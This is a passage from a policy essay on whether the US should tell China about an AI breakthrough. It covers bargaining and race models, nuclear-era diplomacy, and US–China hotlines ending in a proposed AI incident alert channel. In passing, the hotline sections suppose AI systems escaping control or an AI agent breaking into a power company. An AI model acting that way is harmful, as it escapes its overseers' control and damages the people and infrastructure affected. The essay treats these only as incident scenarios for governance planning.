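| 30% | 4 | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| 45% | 4 | 4.05 | 6.05 |

A promise from the leader matters most between 20 and 45 percent. At 30 percent, for example, the follower should wait if it expects the leader to be generous later, and act otherwise. At 45 percent the follower can wait without any promise, and at 20 percent no believable promise is quite large enough to justify waiting.

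Powell shows more generally that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. In the example, the leader could get 4 by fighting now and 6.2 by fighting later, a shift of 2.2, while avoiding a conflict saves the two countries only 2 in total. The speed of the shift also matters, because if it took place in many small steps, the leader could compensate the follower a little at each one. This is a reason to worry more about AI that rapidly accelerates AI research than about a lead that grows slowly over several years.

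Learning the truth about a rival can also make war more likely. In the 1930s, British leaders made concessions to Hitler partly because they didn't know how much he wanted. By Powell's account, after he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, they grew more confident that he wanted more than they were willing to give, and so they were less uncertain about him when they went to war. A call that convinced a follower that the breakthrough was real could also make war more likely.

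The result in this example depends on how much a conflict would harm each side. If the harm to each were more than 4 instead of 1, the follower would wait even with a later chance of 20 percent. The harm from a war between nuclear powers could easily exceed anything they hoped to gain from AI, so limited sabotage is a more plausible response than an invasion or a missile strike. Even so, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and concludes that there is a significant risk of war before one country develops it, mostly because of the commitment problem. Other researchers think such a war is unlikely. Much depends on whether the follower thinks it can act without much harm to itself and keep the fighting limited.

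### Giving the leader a reason to keep its word

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One option is to make a public promise with a heavy penalty for breaking it. In the worked example, the leader would gain 2.2 by breaking a promise to give the follower 3, so the penalty would have to be larger than 2.2.

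Patell and Guest doubted that ordinary political penalties would be large enough to deter a country from breaking its promises. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. Other countries usually punish bad faith the next time they deal with the offender, but they may have little power to do so once it is dominant. And if AI made that country vastly richer, a penalty that looks enormous today might seem trivial.

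Intentions can change too. A president who sincerely promises restraint may be out of office when the promise is tested, or may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. Patell and Guest therefore also looked at "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten its rivals' survival, whatever a later government wanted. The strongest versions depend on technology that does not exist yet.

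A leader can have selfish reasons to limit its own advantage. Suppose it could restrict the military use of its breakthrough so that the follower kept a 45 percent chance instead of falling to 20 percent. It could then give the follower 0.95 now and 3.05 later, for a total of 4, and keep 6 for itself, compared with only 4 from an immediate conflict. Fearon made the same point about rising powers, which can have an incentive to give away or limit some of their new strength to avoid an attack.

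The leader may not need to reassure the follower completely. Patell and Guest noted that a rival might doubt that AI can produce lasting dominance, that the United States will get there, or that it would use its power to destroy other states. If a rival expects to catch up eventually, the promise needs to last only until then. In the example, a follower that expected its chance to fall to 40 percent would act, but evidence that raised its estimate to 45 percent would change its mind. Such small changes in belief are a more realistic aim for a phone call than trust. An agreement would also have to give each side time to respond if the other cheated, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) modelled how quickly that time might run out during a pause.

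### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

A follower that can't or won't attack can still race harder and spend less effort on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score always wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

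A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The losing team's payoff depends on "enmity". If enmity is 1, seeing a rival succeed is as bad as a disaster, and if it is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. The maximum capability determines how much skill matters compared with cutting safety. When it is low, the teams are so similar in skill that a small cut in safety can decide the race.

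Armstrong and colleagues compared the risk when no team knows any team's capability, even its own, when each team knows only its own, and when every team knows all the teams' capabilities. Their formulas give these results for two teams.

| Enmity and maximum capability | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, maximum 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
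| Enmity 0.5, maximum 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is the safest case in both rows, but governments can hardly forget what their own companies can do. A government deciding whether to call a rival is therefore choosing between the last two columns. In the upper row, sharing information raises the risk of disaster from 33 to 42 percent.

The reason is that teams that know each other's capability cut corners when the race is close. With enmity at 1, a team that knows it is ahead by 0.3 will choose a safety level of only 0.3, accepting a 70 percent chance of disaster, because more caution would tempt its rival to overtake it. If it were ahead by 1, it could be completely safe. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the large risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak. In the upper row, both teams are weak less often than the race is close.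 In the lower row, both teams are always fairly weak, which makes secrecy more dangerous than openness.

The assumption that the highest score always wins is strong, since research involves luck. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) replaced it with a chance of winning that depends on the size of the lead and on how decisive the race is. A country whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's has a 52 percent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 on their scale, and a 65 percent chance when it is 6. With enmity at 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, they found that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above about 6. In less decisive races, public knowledge is safer, because countries that discover a large gap compete less, and countries with similar scores gain less by cutting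 corners.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrated both effects with the Cold War. In 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force already believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. They thought that credible information about the Soviet programme might have prevented the race. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 was credible information, but it showed Washington that the Soviet Union was only slightly ahead, and President Eisenhower responded by giving the delayed American satellite programme a higher priority.

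These cases show how the model works, but they are weak evidence that it is correct, since the missile race and the space race differed in many other ways. The model also leaves out much of what a call might do, because the countries in it can't make agreements or choose what to reveal.

A gap of four to nine months suggests that the United States and China are close, so the effect of talking depends largely on whether a small lead would decide the outcome. If AI that speeds up research turned a few months' lead into a permanent one, telling the follower how close it was could make both sides less careful. If luck and new ideas keep letting companies overtake each other, openness should help. A leader that exaggerates how decisive its breakthrough will be also gives its rival a reason to cut corners.

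### Warnings, secrecy and restraint

A safety warning can also reveal progress. After Anthropic announced that Mythos had found serious flaws in common software, OpenAI's chief executive called the announcement "fear-based marketing". *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that can prove it has found a danger. A warning lets others protect themselves, but a rival may infer that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research, even if it fully believes the warning. Real companies do react quickly to news of progress. According to Ding, OpenAI began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of someone else's breakthrough.

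In one of Ding's numerical examples, the rival speeds up after 61 percent of public warnings. Advanced laboratories have the most to lose from this, so they report 18 percent of their dangerous findings, while the others report 28 percent. If laboratories can also confidentially warn the people who can fix the problem, the rival speeds up after only 8 percent of public warnings. The result reverses if the leader is too far ahead to catch, because news of its progress then discourages the rival.

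Ding's model is about companies, and its confidential reports reach defenders but not the rival. A call to a rival government takes the news directly to the country that might speed up. The call would be safer than a public announcement only if the officials who received the news used it for defence and kept it from their own AI companies. The model still gives some support for warning. If a laboratory's only reward for speaking is a lower chance of a shared accident, it will speak only when the protection outweighs the extra risk from a faster rival.

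*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) made a stronger case for openness. In its model, two companies continually choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. If AI gets ahead of safety, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits. They race when the danger is low and can hold back without a government forcing them to when it is high enough. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible. But if each company sees the other's internal progress only after a delay, a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to maintain. Fudenberg and Koh thought their results might also apply to the United States and China.

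They reached a different conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues partly because the companies in their model can keep responding to each other. In the earlier model, each team chooses its level of safety once, so knowing that a rival is close can only affect how much risk it takes. When the choice repeats, each side can slow down if the other does too, which requires regular information about the other side. A single dramatic announcement of a breakthrough could therefore do harm even if a steady exchange of information would help.

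The models' predictions also differ for a follower that learns it is far behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues expected it to compete less and take fewer risks. But *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people who fell behind in a simplified race tended to make unsafe choices, even when they faced substantial risks themselves and were not especially fond of risk. And in Fearon's model, a follower that expects to fall far behind may attack while it still can, which the race models don't allow for. Proof of a large lead could therefore persuade a follower to give up the race or to sabotage the leader's programme, depending on how much the follower would lose by attempting sabotage and what the leader offered along with the proof.

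## Did governments talk when one side got the atomic or hydrogen bomb first?

Twice between 1944 and 1952, the United States was about to gain a weapon that the Soviet Union did not have, and both times some of its advisers wanted to discuss it with Moscow first. The Soviet Union, which had a spy in the American programme and knew a good deal about what was coming, did not raise the subject either.

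### Telling Stalin before there was a bomb

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned in England that the Americans and British were well on their way to an atomic bomb. He expected the alliance with the Soviet Union to break down after the war and an arms race to follow. *Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950) quotes his July 1944 memorandum, in which he warned that without an agreement on control, any temporary advantage "may be outweighed by a perpetual menace to human security".

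Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the Los Alamos laboratory, explained Bohr's plan in lectures that The New York Review of Books later printed. Bohr wanted Roosevelt, or someone who could speak for him, to talk to Stalin about the future while the two countries were still allies. The Americans would offer cooperation in science and industry, and in return every country would open its dangerous work to the others. Bohr knew that such openness would be out of character for the Soviet government, but hoped the offer might change its policy. He also thought the timing was crucial, writing in March 1945 that if the United States waited until rival programmes were far advanced, its approach might have "the appearance of an attempt to coercion".

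By then Bohr had already lost the argument. In *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, Roosevelt and Churchill (1944) rejected "the suggestion that the world should be informed" and ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities. Bohr had suggested telling only Stalin. A long talk with Roosevelt that August had greatly encouraged him, but the president may have been less interested than he seemed. According to *Bush's Memo of Conference* (Bush, 1944), Roosevelt had apparently pretended not to know what Bohr's go-between, Justice Felix Frankfurter, was talking about.

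In June 1945, a committee advising the new president, Harry Truman, agreed that he should raise the future of atomic energy with Stalin at the Potsdam conference. On July 24, Truman walked around the table and told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon "of unusual destructive force". There is no official record of the conversation, but the State Department's *Editor's Note* collects recollections from Truman, Churchill and two American officials. In these accounts, Truman did not call the weapon atomic or propose discussing it, which Oppenheimer thought was "carrying casualness rather far".

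The war with Japan was one reason for saying so little. James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, recalled in 1958 that he had not wanted Stalin to understand the bomb's power because the Soviet Union might then hurry to enter the war in the Pacific. His recollection is in a document published by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington.

Stalin already knew about the bomb. British plans had reached Moscow in 1941, and the physicist Klaus Fuchs had since passed on the design of the plutonium bomb from Los Alamos. Agents had also reported a test planned for July 10, with an expected yield of 5 kilotons, according to the historian of the Soviet bomb in *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018). But Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief, had suspected that some of the early intelligence was a trap. In May 1945, he and Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet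 bomb project's scientific director, asked for only about 400 more people.

It is less clear what Stalin knew about American intentions. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's book, says Fuchs reported that the Americans would use the bomb against Japan if the test succeeded. But as of 2018, Holloway had seen no Soviet document showing that Moscow knew of the plan, and he believed Hiroshima took Stalin by surprise. Stalin brought forward his attack on Japanese forces by two days. Two weeks after Hiroshima, he made the bomb his government's highest priority, and by 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project in some way. He had learned a lot about the device through espionage, but it took Hiroshima to make him feel that urgency.

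### Stimson's direct approach

Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had doubted at Potsdam that the United States could safely share the bomb with a police state. Seven weeks later he thought it would be a mistake to wait for the Soviet Union to become freer. Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, dated September 11, proposed consulting Britain and then making a direct offer to Moscow. The United States would stop improving and making bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to do the same. It would also lock away its existing bombs, provided that none of the three would use one in war unless all three agreed. They might also share the peaceful uses of atomic energy.

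Stimson admitted that the approach might help the Soviet Union get the bomb "a little sooner". He expected the Soviets to get it in four to twenty years, and thought the timing mattered less than whether they would be willing partners when they did. He wrote that if American diplomats negotiated with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip", the Soviets would grow more suspicious and work harder on their own bomb. He insisted that the offer should come from the United States, because Moscow would not take a conference of many small nations seriously.

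Part of his argument was about character: "the only way you can make a man trustworthy is to trust him". That is a weak answer to a commitment problem, but his offer to stop production and lock up the bombs was a better one because it would have limited what the United States could do with its advantage.

When the cabinet discussed the plan on September 21, it mostly argued about whether to share the secret of the bomb, according to the Department of Energy's *Search for a Policy on International Control*. The navy secretary called the bomb "the property of the American people". In polls that month, about 70 percent of the public and more than 90 percent of the polled members of Congress opposed sharing atomic secrets. But Stimson had not proposed revealing how to make the weapon, as his successor, Patterson, pointed out to Truman in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson)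 to President Truman*. Much of the discussion treated a proposal for a mutual halt as a proposal to give the bomb away, and people make a similar mistake when they take a mutual pause in AI to be a unilateral one.

Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, supported Stimson, telling Truman that secrecy was futile and dangerous in a memorandum now among the *Papers of Harry S Truman*. Byrnes wanted to meet the Soviets first at a conference of foreign ministers in London that September, expecting the bomb to make them easier to deal with. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Byrnes whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket, and the conference achieved little. Byrnes came home wanting neither to threaten the Soviets nor to negotiate with them. He liked a new plan to send the problem to the United Nations, partly because it put off any need to deal directly with the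 Soviets on the substance.

Holloway found that between Hiroshima and the start of UN negotiations in June 1946, Washington and Moscow held no talks about what the bomb meant for them. They agreed only to set up a UN commission. Moscow was not pressing for talks. Stalin wanted his own bomb as quickly as possible, and until he had one he wanted to show that the American bomb didn't frighten him. When the foreign ministers met in Moscow in December 1945, the Soviets put atomic energy last on the agenda.

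### The Baruch Plan

The eventual American offer began with a group led by Acheson and David Lilienthal, an experienced public administrator. They proposed an international authority that would have a worldwide monopoly on the materials and plants needed for bombs and would run most of the dangerous work itself. The group left out penalties so as not to suggest that it mistrusted the Soviet Union. Bernard Baruch, whom Truman chose to present the plan, added a demand that violations bring "immediate and certain" punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto.

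Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a proposal to ban nuclear weapons first and consider how to enforce the ban afterwards. The order of the steps was at least as hard to settle as the two governments' disagreement about the veto. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the authority could ensure that nobody else could build one, so the Soviet Union would have to stop first and trust an American promise to give them up. Gromyko's plan required the United States to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviets were doing.

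In one of the few private exchanges on record, a Soviet diplomat told an aide to Baruch that his country wanted to pursue its policies "without any interference or control from the outside". According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the aide concluded that even stopping bomb production would not persuade the Soviets to accept inspection. The UN commission approved Baruch's proposals on December 31, 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept them from taking effect.

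Cables between Stalin and Molotov, published in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that Moscow's public position became somewhat more flexible. A scientific adviser warned that the position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. On November 9, Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. The proposal could have been the start of a compromise, but it also answered an embarrassing criticism. Stalin's crash programme to build a bomb continued.

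Moscow also knew from Fuchs how small the American arsenal was. According to Carnegie Quarterly, the United States had nine bombs in 1946 and thirteen in 1947, too few to threaten all of the Soviet Union. Stalin did not expect war soon, so he could risk refusing and keep building his own bomb.

### A pledge against the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Within weeks, some American scientists and officials were urging Truman to regain the lead with a hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super". It would get its energy from fusing light atoms and might be hundreds of times more powerful than an atomic bomb, but nobody knew how to make one. The General Advisory Committee (1949), the senior scientific advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission, gave an all-out effort a better than even chance of success within five years, but all eight members present opposed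 it.

Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to renounce the weapon whatever the Soviets did. They argued that existing American atomic bombs would be enough to answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to make the commitment depend on the Soviet response. They proposed inviting other countries to join "a solemn pledge" not to develop such weapons. The pledge would not need inspectors. The committee thought that nobody could be sure a design worked without testing it, and that the United States could probably detect a test from outside Soviet territory, as it had detected the Soviet atomic test weeks before.

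Fermi and Rabi's proposal never reached the president, according to a 1982 account in The New York Review of Books by McGeorge Bundy, who had been President Kennedy's national security adviser. The advisers kept their report secret, as instructed, while supporters of the weapon lobbied hard. Nobody asked Fermi or Rabi to develop their idea. Oppenheimer warned a colleague that any plan looser than the 1946 one would cause too much dissent within the government. The military chiefs told Truman that a "unilateral decision" to hold back would not stop anyone else. This was a fair reply to the majority, but it didn't address Fermi and Rabi's proposal.

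On January 31, 1950, Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb in a meeting that lasted seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build it, and when everyone nodded, he said, "we have no choice". Bundy thought Truman had correctly answered the question he was given, but that the question left out the possibility of an agreement.

Bundy believed that Moscow had made a parallel decision in those same months, or even earlier, without hesitating. Documents released later suggest that the American announcement mattered more than he thought. According to Holloway, Fuchs had sent Moscow a description of an early American design in 1948, and two Soviet groups had begun work on the problem. Soviet physicists recommended going ahead in the summer of 1949. Beria, who was busy with the atomic bomb, did nothing until newspapers reported Truman's decision. He then immediately asked for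 draft decrees, and Stalin signed them before the end of February. Beria told Stalin that the weapon would be difficult and expensive, but that the Soviet Union needed it because the Americans would have it.

### Postponing the first test

The last attempt came in 1952, from a State Department panel on disarmament. Its members included Oppenheimer, Allen Dulles of the CIA, and Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American science during the war (State Department, *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament*, 1952). The panel proposed postponing the first hydrogen bomb test, due that November, and sounding out Moscow about an agreement not to test. Once either country had shown that the weapon worked, a test ban could no longer prevent it from existing.

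Bush took the argument to Acheson, by then secretary of state, who would not try to stop a project with so much technical success and political support. Nobody asked Truman to postpone the test for this purpose. This account comes from Bundy, who had reason to think well of the panel's idea because he was close to the panel. His *Letter to Mr. Allen W. Dulles* (1952) shows that he sent Dulles its minutes that summer.

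On November 1, the United States set off an explosion of about ten megatons. The Soviet government thought the test had involved some thermonuclear reaction, but wasn't certain and did not know how powerful it was. This uncertainty is a problem for the Fermi–Rabi proposal, which relied on tests being easy to detect. The United States could probably have checked whether the Soviet Union was testing, but the reverse would have been much harder. By 1954, the Soviet Union could identify an American hydrogen bomb from radioactive debris collected by its aircraft.

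A short delay in developing the hydrogen bomb would probably have done the United States little military harm. The physicist Herbert York compared the two programmes and concluded that the Americans could have waited for the first Soviet thermonuclear test and still built an equivalent weapon in time. Bundy found this convincing on technical grounds, but thought no president could have survived the political damage if the Soviets had appeared to get the bomb first.

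### Would Stalin have agreed to anything?

Most of the evidence suggests that Stalin would not have given up the atomic bomb. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain of this, and added that Stalin did not expect Truman to give up his bombs either. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) blamed the failure of the Baruch Plan partly on how close Stalin was to having his own bomb, although the first Soviet test came more than two and a half years after the UN commission voted. Holloway agreed with Bohr when he began his research but changed his mind by the end. In his view, Stalin saw the American monopoly as the danger, and a Soviet bomb would end it.

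The failure in 1946 does not show what an offer in 1944 would have achieved. The Soviet project was still very small in 1944, so Stalin would have had less to give up, and he had not yet seen what the bomb could do to a city, as he later did at Hiroshima. But he had approved bomb research in 1942, and it is hard to see what promise from Roosevelt would have persuaded him to rely on American goodwill for decades.

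Holloway still thought Truman should have said more at Potsdam. The president could have told Stalin that each country knew the other was working on a bomb, that the United States meant to use one against Japan, and that they needed to discuss what would happen afterwards. If Stalin had asked for technical details, Truman could have refused. Holloway thought this might have removed some of the bitterness the bomb caused between the two countries, though he admitted that Stalin might have taken it as a threat.

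A ban on hydrogen bomb tests had better prospects, because both countries could have kept their atomic bombs and Soviet territory could have stayed closed to inspectors. Beria's delay also suggests that the Soviet programme depended partly on what the Americans did. However, he may simply have been waiting for his first atomic test to succeed, and the groups he had set up might have produced a weapon anyway. Acheson saw no reason to expect the Soviets to hold back if the Americans did. Bundy thought that "a great opportunity" might have been missed. He complained that nobody had tried, but did not claim that Stalin would have accepted. A refusal in 1950 would have done Washington little harm if it had continued its research while it asked.

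### What carries over to AI

These two cases involve the same countries and the same dictator, so they are a weak basis for general rules. They do show that a government that is behind can have excellent intelligence and still react sharply to a public demonstration or announcement. They also show how easily a government can reject a conditional offer by responding to an unconditional one instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 draft treaty with commentary, is sensibly cautious about precedents, treating them as evidence that governments can adopt a mechanism, but not that it will work for AI.

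How seriously leaders take the danger matters too. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that governments negotiating over AI would fear it about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. It cites a statement on AI risk signed by leading figures in the field from both the United States and China. But in 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the advice of a scientist who was also worried. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) discusses a similar doubt that a broad agreement is likely before the major powers share an idea of what stability in AI would mean.

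The American government owned its hydrogen bomb programme, so Truman could have offered to stop it and then ordered it stopped. A president who made such an offer about AI would need to know what several companies were doing and be able to make them stop. But secrecy rules kept Fermi and Rabi from arguing their case in public, whereas OpenAI's chief scientist was free to call openly for voluntary slowdowns.

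Stealing a design also helped the Soviet Union less than stealing a model might help a government today. The first Soviet bomb was based on the American design that Fuchs had supplied, but the country still had to find uranium and build reactors. Carnegie Quarterly estimated that the Soviets would probably have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, so spies saved them two or three years. Someone who stole an AI model's weights could use the model as soon as they had enough chips. Officials therefore have more reason to guard what they say on a call and to doubt that their lead will last.

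A lead in AI may be brief even if nobody steals the breakthrough. The American leads in nuclear weapons lasted longer, although their length depends on what one compares.

| Weapon | First American test | First Soviet test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | July 1945 | August 1949 | 49 months |
| Thermonuclear device of any high yield | November 1952 (10 megatons) | August 1953 (0.4 megatons) | 9 months |
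| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | November 1952 | November 1955 | 36 months |

The nine-month figure is based on treating two very unequal weapons as equivalent, much as an easy benchmark can make two AI models look closer than they are. With a gap of four to nine months between American and Chinese models, a delay as long as the three months from the scientists' report to Truman's decision would use up a third to three quarters of the lead. A delay as long as the ten months between Hiroshima and the first UN negotiations would be longer than the whole lead.

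The hydrogen bomb proposal relied on tests, and that is the hardest part to copy for AI. Other countries would detect an explosion large enough to prove the design. But a company can train a model that speeds up AI research, test it and use it inside its own data centres without producing any signal that a rival could recognise from abroad. Checking a pledge not to build such a system would require another method, and probably access to the companies or their computers.

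## Would the other side answer, and what can an alert line do?

An alert line is much easier to agree on than a ban, because neither government has to give up a weapon or let inspectors into its laboratories. But it is useful only if the other side answers. Washington and Moscow used theirs dozens of times, whereas Beijing has often left American calls unanswered.

### The line to Moscow

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Soviet embassy in Washington gave its urgent messages home to a telegraph messenger. The ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled that his staff "could only pray" the messenger would not stop to chat with a girl on the way. Ruhl (2024) used the story in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* to show why both governments wanted a faster way to communicate.

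The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct link in June 1963. It used teleprinters, which printed text sent by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, though people later pictured a red telephone. Each government wrote in its own language and left the translation to the other. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) notes that the link used text to give leaders "time to carefully read and then respond".

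The line's first serious test came in June 1967, when Israel went to war with Egypt, Syria and Jordan. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent President Lyndon Johnson a message on the first morning. Three days later, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, off the Egyptian coast. Johnson sent aircraft toward the ship and used the line to tell Kosygin that they were going only to investigate, so that the Soviets would not mistake them for an attack. Kosygin forwarded the message to Egypt's president. On June 10, Kosygin used the line to threaten military action if Israel kept advancing into Syria, and Johnson moved American warships closer to the Syrian coast. The fighting stopped that day.

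Much like the *Liberty* message, an AI alert would be a short factual explanation of something the other side could see and might misread. In 1983 the US defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, called the hotline "invaluable in major crises". Ruhl conceded that such claims are hard to check, because most crisis messages are still secret and nobody can observe how the Cold War would have gone without a hotline.

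### The lines to Beijing

The United States and China have had a presidential line since 1998, a defence line since 2008, a line for incidents in space since 2015 and one for cybercrime since 2016. The presidential line followed a confrontation over Taiwan, but one of its first known uses concerned a third country. Kevin Chen of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, wrote in *A Crisis in Communication* (2023) that President Bill Clinton used it in 1998 to ask the Chinese president, Jiang Zemin, to help talk Pakistan out of testing nuclear weapons, but Pakistan tested them anyway.

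The defence line is slower than the word "hotline" suggests. One capital requests a call or video conference, and the other has 48 hours or more to respond, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline*. Senior officials may talk sooner. Between them, Fortune, Chen, and Freeman and McFarland describe these American attempts to reach Beijing, some on the special lines and some by other means.

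| Year | What had happened | How Beijing responded |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | The United States accidentally bombed China's embassy in Belgrade | Jiang refused Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001 | An American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided | The foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the US ambassador |
| 2009 | Chinese ships surrounded an American surveillance ship | Nobody picked up, and officials talked about 24 hours later |
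| 2020 | Beijing feared an American attack before the US election | A Chinese general took the call |
| 2021 | A mob attacked the US Capitol | A Chinese general talked for over an hour |
| 2022 | The speaker of the US House visited Taiwan | Two American defence chiefs could not reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | An American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon | China's defence minister declined the call |

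The 2001 collision killed the Chinese pilot and forced the American crew to land on the Chinese island of Hainan. The defence line did not exist yet, but the presidential line did. A call on that line also went unanswered, according to Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*.

In February 2023, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to call his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, within hours of the United States shooting down the Chinese balloon. Washington thought the defence line existed for this kind of event. China's defence ministry said Wei had refused the call because the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere". Beijing had also been slow to explain the balloon while it was drifting across the United States. Chen thought Chinese officials had assumed it was a minor matter.

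The equipment worked. David Sedney, who negotiated the defence line for the Pentagon, told Fortune that Chinese staff picked up when Americans made test calls or rang with holiday greetings. But when an American raised something sensitive, the staff promised to call back once their leaders were ready, and then didn't.

This record is biased because it comes mostly from American officials, who had reason to publicise the calls that Beijing ignored. It also contains no case of Beijing calling first in a crisis. An AI incident channel would need Chinese officials to send alerts as well as answer them, and the record offers almost no evidence on whether they would send them.

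### Two ideas of what a hotline is for

Washington sees a hotline as a way to stop a collision or a false report from growing into a war, but Chinese leaders suspect that it makes a collision more likely. Freeman and McFarland summarised the Chinese view as "seatbelts for speeders". Just as a driver who feels protected may drive faster, the United States may send more ships and aircraft close to China if it expects to resolve any accident by talking. If China agreed to rules for such encounters, it could also seem to accept that American forces have a right to be there.

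Chinese military writers also see a crisis as a chance to show resolve and gain bargaining power, and a government might lose that chance by answering too soon. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University argues that Beijing puts its ability to retaliate, and the secrecy that protects it, ahead of reassuring its rival. Another Chinese scholar, Hu Bo, points out that the United States and the Soviet Union were roughly equal in military power, while China is weaker than the United States and so can't risk being as open. A country that is behind in AI could make the same argument.

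Even officials who wanted to answer might not be able to. In the Chinese system, the top leaders first agree on a response, which can take days. A junior official who talked to Americans before then could face charges of foreign influence.

Beijing did take two calls from General Mark Milley, then the top American officer. In autumn 2020, Chinese officers worried that President Donald Trump would start a conflict before the election. Participants in unofficial dialogue told the Pentagon, and Milley reportedly said to his counterpart, "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time." After the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, he called again to say that the American government was stable.

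In both cases Beijing feared what the United States might do next and wanted to find out. In 1999, 2001 and 2023, it was angry about something that had already happened. This explanation fits the record well, but it relies on only two successful calls, both made by the same general. If it is right, a follower that feared a surprise attack using a new AI system would be fairly likely to answer a leader that called to reassure it. A call to explain that an American AI agent had already broken into a Chinese power company would be more like the 2023 balloon call.

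China's agreement to set up the channel is weaker evidence. Freeman and McFarland found that Beijing often negotiates new lines after a crisis to repair relations, then suspends contact when the next crisis comes. Elmgren and Koh saw a possible sign of change in the Chinese account of the May 2026 summit, which called on both sides to "make better use of communication channels", including military ones. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* also noted that account.

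There is also more reason to expect China to answer a call about AI than one about a spy plane. Xi has called for systems to warn of and respond to "technological loss of control", and China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. The "speeders" objection is weaker when the accident happens at a company, since an American developer is unlikely to test its models less carefully just because the State Department has a line to Beijing. The objection still applies to armed forces that send autonomous weapons close to China's coast.

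### How an AI alert would work

The most detailed public designs come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, proposed a standing body with four functions:

1. It would develop shared definitions of AI risks and incidents.
2. The two governments would use it to exchange information routinely about risks, incidents and their own rules.
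3. It would establish procedures for notifying the other side of an incident.
4. After an incident, officials would meet to review what had happened.

Only the third function resembles a hotline. The first two would prepare officials to use it, since a government that receives an alert about an escaped agent needs to know what the sender means by "escaped". The review would let them correct the procedure before the next incident.

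Godek and Elmgren modelled this body on the talks the two militaries have held under a 1998 maritime agreement. They thought such talks could last if the meetings were regular, the subject was narrow and both sides gained something. But the precedent is mixed. According to Chen, the Chinese delegation did not appear in 2020 after a disagreement over the agenda, and Beijing cancelled the 2022 talks after the Taiwan crisis.

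Elmgren and Koh, who worked out the alert in more detail, would limit it to sudden events in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is misused or attacked. The event would also have to endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response. They would exclude a model that slowly became less reliable. They would also exclude an attack that one government clearly blamed on the other, and leave it to other channels.

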